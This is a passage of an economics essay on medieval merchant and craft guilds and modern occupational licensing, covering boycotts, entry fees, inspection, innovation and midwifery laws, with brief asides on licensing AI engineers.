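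A guild with this power may not choose the efficient number of merchants. Its members care about their own profits, and in the example each newcomer reduces the trade per merchant, so they would prefer the smallest guild the ruler will accept. That is 50 members, because with fewer than 50 merchants in the city the ruler could safely admit outsiders one at a time. In a guild of 50, each member handles 150 marks of trade instead of 100, but the city's total trade falls from 10,000 marks to 7,500.

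The same number of merchants, fifty, could have traded safely without a guild. In this example, the guild could expand trade by a third but does not want to. A ruler might persuade it to admit more merchants by lowering their taxes, and von der Fehr and Harbord think such bargains could partly reconcile the two views of guilds.

Greif's model cannot establish how a real guild would behave, because it assumes that the guild announces boycotts automatically. He leaves for later research how members choose their leaders and what those leaders want for themselves.

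### Who made trade safe

In *The Economics of Guilds* (Ogilvie, 2014), the economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie argues that public authorities provided most of merchants' security. She cites the ruler of Champagne, who declared in 1148 that attacks on foreign merchants would ruin his fairs. He and his successors used highway police, diplomatic penalties and military force to protect everyone who came. Ogilvie finds that the most successful trading centres, including Bruges, Venice and later Amsterdam, also gave guarantees to all merchants. Amsterdam barred merchant guilds.

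Guilds pressed rulers for guarantees for their own members, usually in return for payments or favours. Ogilvie adds that merchants outside the guilds obtained guarantees easily. Guild members often sought individual guarantees as well, which suggests that the guild's guarantee was not enough.

She also blames guilds for much of the danger. In 1162 about 1,000 members of the Pisan guild in Constantinople attacked the 300 members of the Genoese guild. The fighting lasted two days, and the Pisans looted goods worth 30,000 gold coins. Greif uses the same attack as evidence that merchants abroad needed protection. The two readings are compatible, since merchants may have needed a guild partly because their rivals had one.

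The example of Champagne is less damaging to Greif's argument than it first seems, because the ruler in his model also wants the fair as a whole to prosper and mistreats merchants only when the victims are few. But the rulers of Champagne kept up a costly system that protected everyone, and it is hard to see why they needed a guild to make them do so.

### Guilds as partners of the ruler

Most merchant guilds did little foreign trade. *The Political Economy of Merchant Guilds* (Dessí and Ogilvie, 2004) describes the typical guild as an association of traders in one town, with a monopoly granted by the town's ruler. Foreign branches came later and depended on the home guild. Greif's model does not apply to the local guilds, because a strong ruler could punish his own subjects for boycotting him. Even abroad, rulers sometimes faced force rather than a boycott. When the ruler of Ceuta, in North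 Africa, confiscated Genoese goods in 1231, the Genoese fleet attacked him.

Dessí and Ogilvie propose that rulers used the local guilds to raise money. A ruler who cannot observe how well trade is going has to rely on tax collectors, who can falsely report a bad year and keep the difference. Suppose taxes could raise 100 marks in a bad year and 300 in a good one, and the two are equally likely. A ruler who cannot check these reports can demand only 100 marks each year, and the collector keeps the other 200 in good years. A rich collector could pay the ruler a fair price in advance for the right to collect taxes, but most collectors were too poor.

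A merchant guild could pool its members' capital and pay the ruler, for example, 100 marks before trading began and 100 afterwards, giving him the full average of 200 a year. In exchange, he would exempt the guild from other taxes and let it exclude competitors, so its members could charge enough to cover the payments. At first the ruler would take all the profit, but the guild could demand a share as it drove out rivals who could replace it.

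Consumers lose from a guild's monopoly if the ruler could otherwise have checked the tax rate. He would have ordered a low rate in bad years, so that a collector who falsely reported a bad year would raise less money. Buyers would have paid lower prices in those years, but a guild with a monopoly charges them the full monopoly price.

The records fit this account well. Rulers across Europe sold or granted monopolies to merchant guilds, and Spanish guilds regularly helped fund wars in exchange for privileges. The theory also explains why the guilds lasted so long. By 1550 most European rulers could protect trade themselves, yet merchant guilds survived for centuries in France, Spain and the German lands. They declined early in England and the Netherlands, where rulers had found other ways to tax and borrow.

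Greif accepts that guilds sought profits and that rulers often granted local monopolies for tax reasons. But he asks why powerful rulers helped foreign merchants to organise if guilds were only cartels. He also argues that a cartel should reduce trade, whereas trade grew after rulers recognised foreign merchants' organisations. He points out that exclusive rights did not stop merchants from joining, since any German could enter a Kontor and some English guilds admitted people from other towns for a fee.

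Dessí and Ogilvie explain the rulers' motives well. Foreign guilds paid for their privileges, and their arrival weakened the local guild's bargaining position. Greif's evidence on trade is harder to explain with a pure cartel theory. After an agreement of 1161, Genoa's trade with North Africa rose from at most 500 lire a year to more than 1,000, although the cut in customs duty was small. But Greif says in a note that this agreement held because Genoa and the ruler were political allies. The rise in trade therefore shows that security mattered to merchants, but not whether boycotts provided it.

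*The Rise and Fall of the Merchant Guilds* (Gelderblom and Grafe, 2010) compares commercial institutions across premodern Europe. According to von der Fehr and Harbord's summary, it found that guilds protected merchants from violence and confiscation and helped them enforce contracts. It ranks the "power of exclusion" as the highest form of control a guild could have. The Merchant Adventurers, a company of English traders in Antwerp and Middelburg, could shut others out of the cloth trade. Gelderblom and Grafe value this power because it stopped outsiders from enjoying benefits that members had paid for, and they call it anachronistic to explain guilds as collusion. But a cartel needs the same power, so we cannot tell which theory is right from the fact that a guild had it.

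### What exclusive privileges added

The Hansa's victories over Bruges show that merchants could hold a powerful city to its promises by acting together. It is much less clear that they needed exclusive privileges. The income from such privileges at home was a plausible reason to obey the guild, but the best-documented ways of enforcing a boycott are patrols, confiscation and the threat of death. The Maghribi traders also acted together, and they had no formal guild.

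Expulsion was also a weak punishment when expelled merchants could sell elsewhere, as Bremen's did. The Hansa could have strengthened it by closing more markets to outsiders, but this would have enlarged its monopoly and raised prices for everyone who bought from its members. Customers in the home towns already paid for the bond every year through the guild's control of retail trade, even when there was no boycott to enforce.

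The Hansa kept its privileges after they were no longer needed. By Greif's account, its disputes after 1360 were over trading rights rather than security, and it crushed competing groups whether or not they were more efficient. In 1370 it obtained exclusive rights over the fairs of Skåne, in southern Sweden. According to Ogilvie, English and Dutch merchants withdrew and the fairs shrank. After 1440, the Norwegian crown began to reduce the Hansa's privileges in Bergen, Dutch merchants came in, and trade grew.

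## What craft guilds did to entry, quality and new methods

Craft guilds, whose members made goods or provided services, were closer to licensed professions than merchant guilds were. They decided who could do the work, how it should be done and whether the result was good enough to sell. Customers probably paid more as a result, and historians disagree about what they got in return.

### How a craft guild worked

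The town or the ruler usually granted a guild its exclusive right by charter. For weavers, the right could cover buying wool and yarn, hiring workers and using looms, as well as weaving. By the thirteenth century, according to Ogilvie, people in most European towns needed a guild's licence to work in industry or commerce.

A boy usually started as an apprentice, working for a master for several years with little or no pay. He then became a journeyman, whom masters hired by the day, usually at capped wages. Many guilds made journeymen spend years travelling from town to town. To become a master, a journeyman often had to pass an exam or make a masterpiece, a sample of work for the masters to judge. Only masters could run a workshop or belong to the guild, so the guild was an association of employers that also controlled their employees. In 1781 a pinmakers' guild in Normandy fined a journeyman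 five years' wages for breaking its rules by leaving his job.

Guild officers inspected members' work and fined those who broke the rules. In the cloth trades they sealed each piece that passed, and members often could not legally sell unsealed cloth. Public courts punished people outside the guilds. In 1662 a court in Bohemia fined three villagers for buying cheap clothes from non-guild tailors. In 1742 a German court jailed a villager's wife for selling nails from elsewhere, after the local nailsmith complained.

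Guilds paid the authorities for this help, much as merchant guilds did. In *Thinking Carefully About Inclusiveness*, Ogilvie (2020) lists cash, cheap loans, a share of guild revenues, help with collecting taxes and military support. The 43 guilds in one of her samples spent an average of 1,759 days of a master's wages a year on lobbying. A few large spenders may have raised that average, since one German weavers' guild spent only 115 days' wages. Marginal Revolution's *The European Guilds* quotes a smaller sample of 14 guilds from her 2019 book, in which lobbying made up 28% of the average guild's spending.

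The authorities also profited from quarrels between guilds. In 1776 Turgot, the French finance minister who tried and failed to abolish the guilds, told the king that these conflicts were among the richest sources of profit for "the people of the Palace". A government has little reason to question a guild's rules when it shares the profits they produce.

### Who could become a master

Much of the evidence on entry comes from a database that Ogilvie compiled for her book *The European Guilds* (2019). It contains 17,384 observations (12,051 qualitative and 5,333 quantitative) from 1,032 sources on guilds in 23 present-day countries. Each observation records what a guild, or a group of guilds, did at a particular time, such as charging a fee or banning a technique. Ogilvie built the database to get a better idea of what was usual, because a single case shows only what was possible, and people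 can find a case to fit almost any theory of guilds. But it covers only guilds whose records survive, and only activities that interested the people who kept the records and the historians who studied them.

In a review of Ogilvie's *The European Guilds*, the historian Jan de Vries (2019) objected that the book's observations mix real events with written rules and the claims of interested parties. A rule against selling bad cloth does not show that anyone obeyed it. In another review, Schalk (2020) complained that Ogilvie treats all market regulation by guilds as rent-seeking. He thought some of it may have helped customers and workers in small markets.

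Fees are easier to interpret than rules or complaints. Ogilvie found that the right to work as a master cost an average of 276 days of a labourer's wages across 1,102 guilds. Feasts, gifts and other charges were extra, adding between 25% and 60% in sixteenth-century Ghent. Some guilds charged far more, such as the Parisian grocers, who charged a journeyman about nine years' wages. In a sample of 245 guilds, masters' sons paid 43% of what other local applicants paid.

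Some guilds also let people skip the training that supposedly justified their monopoly. In the mid-eighteenth century, fewer than half of the new masters in the Paris goldsmiths' guild had served a proper apprenticeship. A third were masters' sons who had not been apprentices, and a quarter had obtained special "privileges". Among the ribbon-makers of Rouen, fewer than a tenth had served an apprenticeship. The sons may have learned the trade at home, so they did not necessarily lack skill. Admission by privilege is harder to justify, because guilds often sold such places to anyone who could afford them.

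Prak, Crowston and colleagues (2020), in *Access to the Trade*, found guilds more open than this evidence suggests. They collected records of over 100,000 masters in 27 towns and 450,000 apprentices in 21, mostly from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. In 62% of the guilds, most new masters came from outside the town. Masters' children made up half or more of the new masters in only one guild in seven. Some guilds were even more open than their towns. Locals made up 23% of Amsterdam's tailors but 47% of its population. Haarlem's dyers were more closed than their town, with 83% locals compared with 52% in the town overall.

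Guilds were generally more closed in small towns. Wildberg, a weaving town of under 2,000 people in the Black Forest, was an extreme case, with over 90% of its weavers following their fathers into the trade. Large towns needed migrants to maintain their populations, and their guilds found it hard to police everyone who worked in the suburbs.

These findings and Ogilvie's can both be true, because they measure different things. Suppose a guild has 100 masters. Five die or retire each year, and the guild replaces them with two masters' sons and three outsiders. By Prak and colleagues' measure, this guild is fairly open, since 60% of its new masters are outsiders. But that measure doesn't count the people who couldn't join. If another 50 competent people want to join, the guild is keeping the trade much smaller than it would otherwise be.

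A guild could also make money by admitting outsiders. If scarcity permanently raised a master's income by 20 florins a year, the increase would be worth 200 florins at a discount rate of 10%. The guild could sell a place to a stranger for nearly that much, and its existing members would benefit. Ogilvie says guilds let outsiders in both for these fees and because many townspeople died young and left places to fill.

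The two sides' figures on kinship differ less than their conclusions. Sons of members made up 37% of the masters in Ogilvie's sample of 499 guilds. In the data of Prak and colleagues, masters' children averaged between 21% and 30% of new masters, depending on the half-century. Neither figure measures exclusion well, because sons often followed their fathers into a trade even where there was no guild, as over 60% of textile workers did in industrial Lancashire. Schalk, one of Prak's co-authors, makes this objection to Ogilvie's figures.

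Prak and colleagues refute the idea that most guilds were family clubs, at least for men. They leave women out of their comparison because almost every guild excluded them. They infer that the burden on customers should have been modest, except where guilds had strict quotas, because so many people could share in the monopoly. But if the number of workshops is fixed, customers pay no less when the workshops pass to strangers instead of masters' sons.

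Prices are a more direct sign of restricted supply. Ogilvie compiled the available comparisons and found that guild prices averaged 47% above competitive ones. In fourteenth-century London, the fishmongers' guild charged 54% more than competitors outside it. But few such comparisons survive, and people may have been more likely to record large differences than small ones. Guild goods might also have cost more because they were better.

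### Whether inspection and training protected buyers

The argument for inspection is that it keeps careful work profitable when buyers cannot judge quality. A merchant in a distant town may be unable to tell durable cloth from cloth that will soon wear out, so he pays only what average cloth is worth. Careful weavers then lose money on their extra work and stop doing it. A guild can prevent this by inspecting every piece and sealing only the good ones. Bo Gustafsson argued in 1987 that craft guilds arose mainly to guarantee a minimum quality, and Gary Richardson has argued that manufacturers' guilds typically committed their members to making high-quality goods. Ogilvie, in *Can We Rehabilitate the Guilds?*, quotes both in order to dispute them.

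The economic historian S. R. Epstein was one of the guilds' main defenders, but in *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe* (1998) he doubted that they existed to guarantee quality. He noted that town authorities or merchants could guarantee it just as well, and did so in late medieval Douai and Milan. He thought the main purpose of guilds was training. Craft skills are hard to explain in words, so a boy had to learn by working beside a master. The master benefited from teaching only once the apprentice could do useful work, and lost that benefit if the apprentice left early. A dishonest master could also use the boy as cheap labour and teach him nothing. By enforcing the contract on both sides, a guild made training worthwhile. Epstein therefore described guilds as "cost sharing rather than price-fixing cartels".

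David de la Croix, Matthias Doepke and Joel Mokyr argued in 2018 that people in societies organised around clans learned mainly from relatives, whereas European guilds let people learn from strangers, so good methods could spread further. Ogilvie replies that guilds favoured relatives too, especially where extended families were strong, as in Italy and Spain. She cites a study of 42 guilds in Peking, only one of which restricted entry to members' sons and brothers. But that study dates from 1928, and Ogilvie accepts that historians know too little about Chinese clans for a firm comparison. The figures from Prak and colleagues fit the claim that Europeans often learned from strangers. Only 4% of apprentices in London's guilds, and 2% in Liverpool's, were masters' children.

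It is less clear that training needed a guild. In *Frequently Asked Questions about Guilds*, Ogilvie reports that 60% of Italian guilds had no training requirements, and that between a third and a half of guild apprentices dropped out. In Amsterdam, even in trades without a guild, parents could sign a contract with a master and take him to court if he broke it. Some successful industries needed little formal training. When a new kind of weaving reached the Black Forest in the 1580s, established weavers complained that peasants were selling cloth abroad after only weeks or months of learning. But weaving was easier than goldsmithing, so Epstein's argument may still hold for more difficult crafts.

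The best evidence on inspection comes from the account books of the Wildberg weavers' guild, which Ogilvie studied. The guild imposed many fines for bad cloth, but they were smaller than its fines for any other offence. Epstein replied that the large number of fines showed serious concern for quality. Ogilvie thinks there were so many offences because the fines were too small to stop them. If inspectors caught one bad cloth in five, even a fine of four times what a weaver saved by skimping on the cloth would not have deterred him.

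The inspectors had to judge fellow members of their guild. One said in 1660 that the sealing went very badly and that anyone who mentioned it "incurs great enmity". They also had little reason to learn to detect less obvious faults, and they mostly checked features such as size, which buyers could see for themselves. Merchants soon began to inspect the cloth when they bought it. Wildberg may not be typical, given how closed its guild was, but other guilds were lenient too. London's companies often let members off with an apology or a minor fine, even for deliberately falsifying goods. The city's pewterers were much stricter with provincial workshops, fining them on flimsy pretexts and sharing the proceeds with the Crown.

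A dispute in Wildberg in 1661 shows how a guild could use inspection against cheap goods. The guild refused to seal the cloth of the weaver Jacob Zeyher, complaining that he made "absolutely terrible cloths", sold them very cheaply and did the craft great harm. Zeyher answered that his customers in Offenburg, in a neighbouring territory, would buy only that cloth, in that width. Epstein argued that the guild was only stopping Zeyher from misusing its trade mark. Ogilvie replied that the guild never mentioned such misuse in its complaint, and that it also refused to let him sell the cloth without a seal.

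Nobody can now tell how bad Zeyher's cloth was. If the guild's aim had been to inform buyers, it could have let him sell the cloth without its seal. The seal would have worked as certification, and customers in Offenburg could have decided whether the low price made up for the poor quality. The guild instead forbade the sale, which made the seal a licence and protected other weavers from a cheaper competitor.

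Ogilvie's general view is that the right quality is whatever customers want at the price. This makes sense for cloth, because a bad piece harms the person who buys it. A minimum standard is easier to defend for AI systems, since they may harm people who aren't customers. Still, the guilds' fines were weak and their inspectors reluctant, and a profession that judges its own members may be just as lenient when the victims are strangers.

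### New tools and techniques

A fourteenth-century Catalan writer imagined a shoemaker whose new tools let him make 70 shoes a day while others made 20, and predicted that this would ruin 100 or 200 shoemakers. Many guild members likewise thought there was a fixed amount of work, so a faster method would put some of them out of business.

In a famous dispute among ribbon-makers, guilds fought to keep out the multi-shuttle ribbon frame, a loom that wove several ribbons at once. A ban at home could not stop cheap ribbons from coming in from elsewhere. According to Ogilvie, most European governments therefore also blocked imports from the Netherlands and Basel, where people used the frame. In Basel, rural cottage weavers worked the new looms. According to the Historisches Museum Basel, the city's weavers managed to reconstruct the machine around 1670, and it gave them an edge over their French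 competitors.

The historian Reinhold Reith defends the guilds by arguing that people mostly exaggerated the advantages of such machines. Ogilvie replies that a guild had no reason to spend money fighting a useless machine, and Basel's success supports her. Epstein later suggested that guilds opposed some new methods because they could damage cloth or were still untested. Ogilvie answers that customers would simply have stopped buying bad cloth. Her answer works for ribbons, whose faults soon become obvious, but some technologies have dangers that customers cannot see in time. For example, a body of AI engineers might limit how much AI research can be done by AI systems. That could make the research safer, but it would also protect the engineers' jobs.

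Epstein also argued that guilds helped new techniques spread, mostly unintentionally. Journeymen carried methods from town to town, and inventors inside a guild could profit from an idea before others copied it. Rural industry, the guilds' main rival, adopted new techniques but, in his view, produced few of its own.

Ogilvie doubts that guilds were necessary to spread or encourage new methods. About 300,000 migrant workers were moving around Europe in 1750, and only a minority were guild journeymen. Holland in its golden age and eighteenth-century England did not require journeymen to travel, yet new methods spread quickly in both. A guild monopoly was also a poor reward for invention, because it was permanent and benefited every master, whether or not he had invented anything, whereas a patent rewards the inventor for a limited time.

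She also thinks the guilds' defenders contradict themselves by describing guilds as too weak to block new methods but strong enough to promote them. Epstein can answer this objection, at least for journeymen, because travelling workers spread techniques even if nobody intends it. Some workshops may also be outside a guild's control. Epstein notes that only 32% of more than 10,000 master craftsmen in Vienna belonged to a guild in 1736.

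Historians still disagree about whether guilds held back innovation, as *Between Innovation and Resistance* (2024), a study of Italian ribbon-making, confirms. *Apprenticeship, Flexibility, and Rigidity* argues that the idea of a conflict between craft and innovation was probably invented in the nineteenth century. But Schalk, who criticises much of Ogilvie's book, finds its chapter on innovation convincing. The ribbon frame fits Ogilvie's view that guilds accepted new methods when established masters had nothing to lose and fought those that threatened the masters' incomes.

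### Places and periods without strong guilds

Guilds were always stronger in some places than in others, and governments eventually abolished them, so historians can compare trades with and without them. The table gives four cases from Ogilvie in which guilds lost power.

| Place and date | What changed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch towns, 1750s | Some town governments made guilds lower their entry barriers | Many poorer people, especially women, entered crafts and trades |
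| Brno, 1760s | The wool weavers' guilds lost control over entry and technology | The industry immediately began to grow |
| France, 1791 | The state abolished guilds | Tens of thousands of people applied to practise trades that guilds had controlled |
| Aachen, early nineteenth century | The city abolished guilds | Textile work expanded in the countryside and factories opened in nearby towns |

The Dutch and French cases are good evidence that guilds had been keeping people out. Many newcomers entered soon after the barriers fell, and it seems unlikely that so many had some other reason to enter just then. But the number of newcomers does not measure the quality of their work. Brno and Aachen are weaker evidence, because other things, such as demand for cloth or the machinery available, may have changed at the same time.

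The West Riding of Yorkshire is a better test of whether an industry needed guild inspection. Its weavers had no guild to check their cloth or set their prices, and merchants and customers judged the quality when they bought it. By the eighteenth century it had Europe's most successful industry in worsted, a light woollen cloth, and it adopted new techniques quickly. Yorkshire's success shows that an industry could prosper without guild inspection, but it doesn't rule out that inspection was useful elsewhere, especially for goods such as medicines, whose faults are harder to see.

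Comparisons of whole countries are weaker evidence. England and the Low Countries had the weakest guilds in Europe and the fastest growth, while Germany, Spain and Scandinavia had strong guilds and grew slowly. De Vries finds this comparison unconvincing, since north-western Europe differed from the rest of the continent in many other ways. Ogilvie agrees that the pattern doesn't prove causation and says landlords and villages mattered more than guilds, because most people worked in farming.

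She also cites a more careful comparison of 85 cities between 1000 and 1800, by the political scientist David Stasavage. Population later grew more slowly in cities where guilds revolted and won seats on the council. Failed revolts had no such effect, which helps separate the effect of guild power from that of whatever made a city likely to have a revolt. Cities where revolts succeeded may still have differed in other ways, and population is only a rough measure of prosperity.

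Guilds could survive for centuries even if they did more harm than good. Each customer lost only a little from higher prices and so had little reason to organise, while the masters had a lot to gain and were already organised. Epstein points out that guilds ended because states abolished them, and he denies that they had failed to adapt. Ogilvie thinks that governments in England and the Low Countries, where merchant guilds also declined early, had gradually stopped enforcing guild privileges as parliaments limited what rulers could grant and towns competed with one another. The last guilds in Europe survived until 1883.

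Authorities could also open a trade and then close it again. In the Dutch town of 's-Hertogenbosch, as Prak and colleagues recount, every member of the butchers' guild in the later eighteenth century was the son or son-in-law of a member. Some joined as toddlers. The meat hall had a fixed number of stalls, which belonged to the butchers' families. In 1770 the commander of the local garrison complained that the butchers were overcharging his soldiers, and the town let in outside suppliers. Several new butchers arrived, eight of them Jewish, and undercut the guild.

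In 1773 the guild protested that the newcomers charged less only because their meat was bad. The town restored the guild's privileges on condition that it restrain its prices. The guild may have been right about the meat, or the newcomers may have been content with a smaller profit. The town could have found out by inspecting the meat, without limiting the number of butchers.

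## What modern licensing does to entry, prices and safety

Economists who study modern licensing can often tell how much harm bad work does, which historians of guilds seldom can. Governments now record wages, employment and causes of death, and economists can compare places that require a licence with places that do not. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) shows that many occupations require a licence in some American states but not in others. Opticians, for example, need one in 21 states but not in the other 29. About one in five employed Americans of working age holds an occupational licence.

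Most of these studies find that licensing raises pay and keeps people out of the licensed occupation. The results on safety vary much more, and economic theory helps to explain why.

### Why a minimum standard can help

The economist George Akerlof gave the classic argument in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), named after American slang for bad cars. The owner of a used car knows whether it is good, but buyers cannot tell, so good and bad cars sell for the same price.

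Suppose 100 people own cars they value at amounts spread evenly between nothing and $20,000. Buyers value each car at 50% more than its owner does, so every sale could benefit both sides, but buyers can't judge a car's quality. At a price of $10,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $5,000 to its owner and $7,500 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $10,000. If the price drops to $7,500, the owners of the better cars withdraw, and the average car on offer is worth only $5,625 to a buyer. The same happens at every price, so no cars are sold. If buyers could judge quality, all 100 cars could change hands, for a total gain of $500,000.

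A minimum standard can revive this market. If the law forbids the sale of any car worth less than $5,000 to its owner, cars can sell for $15,000. At that price, the cars on offer are worth an average of $10,000 to their owners, and so $15,000 to buyers. Half the cars can now sell, although buyers still cannot tell one from another.

Akerlof thought that licences for doctors, lawyers and barbers reduced buyers' uncertainty about quality, and he listed guarantees and brand names as other remedies. He also warned that private institutions that reduce this uncertainty can concentrate power, with harmful effects.

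In a 1979 paper on "quacks, lemons and licensing", Hayne Leland showed that a minimum standard makes society better off in some cases, but that a profession is likely to set its own standard too high.

An example based on his model, which the blog Healthcare Economist sets out, shows why. Suppose 100 people could work as surveyors. The worst could earn almost nothing in other work and the best could earn $100,000, with the rest spread evenly between them. Clients cannot tell them apart, so every surveyor gets the same pay. Clients will pay more if the average surveyor is better, and less if there are more surveyors. Each surveyor's yearly pay is $150,000, plus one and a half times what the average surveyor could earn elsewhere, minus $1,750 for each surveyor at work.

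| Who may work | Surveyors at work | Pay | Surveyors' total gain over other work | Clients' total gain | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 75 | $75,000 | $2.8 million | $4.9 million | $7.7 million |
| The best 80 | 80 | $100,000 | $3.2 million | $5.6 million | $8.8 million |
| The best 50 | 50 | $175,000 | $5.0 million | $2.2 million | $7.2 million |

If anyone may work as a surveyor, the best 25 stay away because they can earn more than $75,000 elsewhere. Barring the worst 20 raises the average quality of surveyors, and pay rises enough to attract the best 25. There are now more surveyors than before, and both they and their clients gain.

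If the surveyors choose the standard themselves, they make the most money by admitting only 50. Their clients get better work but much less of it, and lose over half of what they gained before. The combined gain to surveyors and clients is lower than with no licence. Defenders of the strict standard could still truthfully say that it had raised the quality of the average surveyor.

The example assumes that better surveyors have better-paid alternatives. Michael Metzger showed in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission that licensing is not always desirable if this assumption fails. In Leland's model, a standard does the most good when clients care a lot about quality, keep buying when prices rise, and can get better quality at little extra cost.

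Both models are about harm to the buyer, so neither can justify a standard meant to protect strangers.

### Entry, pay and prices

Blair and Chung (2019), in *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?*, measured how many people licensing keeps out of a job by comparing the two sides of state borders where the law changes. People on both sides usually live in similar local economies, so if far fewer of them do a job on the side that requires a licence, the law is the likely reason. Blair and Chung found that licensing reduced the supply of labour by an average of 17–27%.

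Kleiner and Soltas reached a similar figure by another method. They used a large government survey that has asked American workers since 2015 whether they hold a licence. From it they calculated the licensed share of each occupation in each state, then compared each occupation with the same one in other states and with other occupations in the same state. Their method relies on differences that look arbitrary, such as dental assistants needing a licence in Minnesota but not in Wisconsin.

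One study found that licensing all workers in an occupation where none were licensed raises hourly wages by 15% and hours by 3%, and reduces employment by 29%. On these averages, a state with 1,000 workers in the occupation earning $25 an hour would end up with about 710 earning $28.75.

The true effects may be somewhat smaller, because some people misreport whether they have a licence. Kleiner and Soltas also acknowledge that they do not fully understand why one state licenses an occupation and another does not. When they compared only closely related occupations within a state, the fall in employment was smaller and no longer statistically significant. But Blair and Chung's result makes it more likely that licensing keeps many people out.

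Newcomers to a licensed occupation give up mostly time. Kleiner and Soltas estimate that a licence requires about 1.4 years of training on average, so the barrier is not obviously lower than a craft guild's entry fee. They also estimate that higher pay makes up for only about 60% of what workers give up to train. They infer this shortfall from the fall in employment, because if the extra pay fully made up for the training, as many people as before would want the job.

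Customers value licensed workers more highly, which offsets about 80% of the rise in prices. Licensing still destroys about 12% of the value that workers and customers get from the occupation, with workers bearing about 70% of the loss and customers about 30%. Under other plausible assumptions about how readily workers change occupations and customers switch to other services, the total loss ranges from about 8% to 22%. Some of those estimates, and the estimate of the customers' loss, are too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

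Workers bear most of the cost of licensing, but a new law often exempts people already in the job, so the cost falls only on later entrants. This may help explain why professions often campaign for licences.

Much of these entrants' extra pay only compensates them for their training, but they would still lose it if expelled. Suppose an AI engineer could earn $200,000 without a licence and 15% more with one. At a discount rate of 10%, that premium of $30,000 a year is worth $300,000 today. If the body caught half of all violations, the threat of losing it would deter violations that gained the engineer up to $150,000. AI engineers might not get the average premium, but the estimate suggests that an ordinary licence could stop someone from breaking a rule for a bonus, though not for a large payout from shares.

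Licensing mostly keeps out people who change occupations often. Kleiner and Soltas divided workers into four groups by how likely people of their age and background were to switch occupations. Licensing cut employment by 51% in the most mobile group and had no detectable effect in the two least mobile groups. People who expect to move on have fewer years to recover the cost of training. Many people enter AI from mathematics, physics and ordinary programming, so a long training requirement might discourage more of them than the average effect of licensing suggests.

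These results come from occupations that some states license and others do not. Kleiner and Soltas say the results reveal little about doctors and lawyers, who need a licence everywhere. Licensing increased what customers were willing to pay by more in occupations that more states license. Extending this pattern to occupations that every state licenses, Kleiner and Soltas estimate that a licence makes customers willing to pay about 50% more, which would be enough to justify licensing.

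In occupations that no state licenses, the same calculation gives an average benefit of zero. These occupations currently include AI engineering, but also waiting tables and operating a till, where bad work rarely hurts anyone. The calculation also leaves out harm to third parties, because Kleiner and Soltas measure the benefit of a licence by what customers will pay. They mention that a badly run building site can injure passers-by, whose safety the customer may be unwilling to pay for.

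### The early midwifery laws

The best evidence that licensing can save lives comes from the licensing of midwives in the United States. In 1900, midwives attended about half of American births, mostly at home, and many midwives had no formal training. Over the next four decades, about 650 women died for every 100,000 births. The leading cause was puerperal fever, an infection that attendants could spread on their hands and instruments.

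Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, studied what happened when states began to require a licence. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states passed such laws, and 18 of them had records from both before and after. The researchers compared changes in maternal deaths in these states with changes elsewhere over the same years, allowing for differences in population, the number of doctors, other health laws, and water and milk quality.

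Licensing midwives reduced maternal deaths by 7–8%, or about 44 fewer deaths per 100,000 births. Midwives attended about 40% of births before the First World War, so if all the improvement was among their patients, those women's deaths fell by about 18%.

The states that licensed midwives might also have been improving public health in other ways. Anderson and colleagues tested this by looking at deaths that a midwife could not have prevented. If people in these states had become more careful about germs, deaths from tetanus and from blood infections unrelated to childbirth should also have fallen. They did not fall noticeably, and neither did deaths from tuberculosis, malaria or influenza. Maternal deaths had not begun to fall before the laws took effect. A similar comparison of American towns between 1900 and 1917 also found fewer maternal deaths where midwives needed a licence.

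Some of the midwifery laws required very little. Mississippi judged applicants on their character, cleanliness and intelligence, with no exam. In South Carolina, midwives attended four births under a nurse's supervision and learned to recognise complications. One official said the teaching covered "what not to do" and basic cleanliness. California and Wisconsin, by contrast, required a midwifery diploma and an exam.

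Even the least demanding midwife licensing laws reduced maternal deaths by about 5%. Laws that required midwives to graduate from a recognised school seemed to have a larger effect, but the difference was too uncertain to show that they worked better. A state could therefore get much of the benefit without requiring long and expensive training.

The laws do not seem to have created a shortage of professional midwives. Their number may even have risen slightly, although that estimate was not statistically significant. The laws may have pushed out many of the neighbours and grandmothers who had helped at a birth or two each year, but nobody counted them. These helpers would have been easier to replace because each professional midwife attended many more births.

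The evidence on babies is weaker. Deaths among all infants fell by about 3%, and deaths among non-white infants, whose mothers were much more likely to use a midwife, fell by nearly 10%. But cities and states were also trying to reduce infant deaths through cleaner milk and campaigns for breastfeeding, so licensing may not explain the whole decline.

The campaign for the laws looked very much like an attempt to restrict competition. Doctors blamed midwives for puerperal fever, and some wanted to abolish midwifery. But studies at the time found that women attended by doctors were more likely to die than women attended by trained midwives. Doctors used forceps too often and could carry infections from other patients. Many midwives were Black or foreign-born and had little political influence to defend themselves.

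The laws nevertheless saved lives, so a licence can be useful even if the motive behind it is selfish. The motive may still have affected who needed a licence. If officials had cared only about infection, they would have had good reason to make doctors take the same lessons.

### Stricter rules in licensed trades

The midwifery laws brought rules to a market that had almost none, whereas most modern reforms make an existing licence slightly harder or easier to get. Anderson and colleagues note that earlier studies generally found that such changes had little effect on consumers' health.

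Electricians are a useful test because their mistakes can kill. In 1981 the economists Sidney Carroll and Robert Gaston compared American states and found that stricter licensing went with fewer electricians per head. Where electricians were scarcer, more people died by accidental electrocution, perhaps because more householders did their own wiring. States differ in other ways that could explain this, such as how many people live on farms. A later study by Morris Kleiner and Kyoung Won Park found little sign that licensing rules affected injuries and deaths among electricians themselves. That result is weaker evidence about customers' safety, since faulty wiring may start a fire years after the electrician has left.

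Carroll and Gaston also suggested that a licence can make service worse in other ways. A practitioner with too many customers may spend less time on each, and one who faces little competition can choose to work somewhere pleasant rather than where practitioners are scarce.

Kleiner and Robert Kudrle measured the quality of dentistry using the dental examinations of new air force recruits. Dental prices were higher in states with stricter licensing, but recruits from those states did not have healthier teeth. The examinations are better evidence than patients' opinions, because patients may not notice poor dental work for years.

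Reforms for nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training, had a similar result. Some American states let them treat patients and prescribe drugs independently, while others require a doctor's involvement. Kleiner and colleagues found in 2016 that the stricter rules raised the price of a routine child check-up by between 3% and 16%. They found no corresponding change in infant deaths or the cost of malpractice insurance. Nurse practitioners have years of training in every state, so the study shows that a doctor's supervision added little to that training, not that the training was unnecessary.

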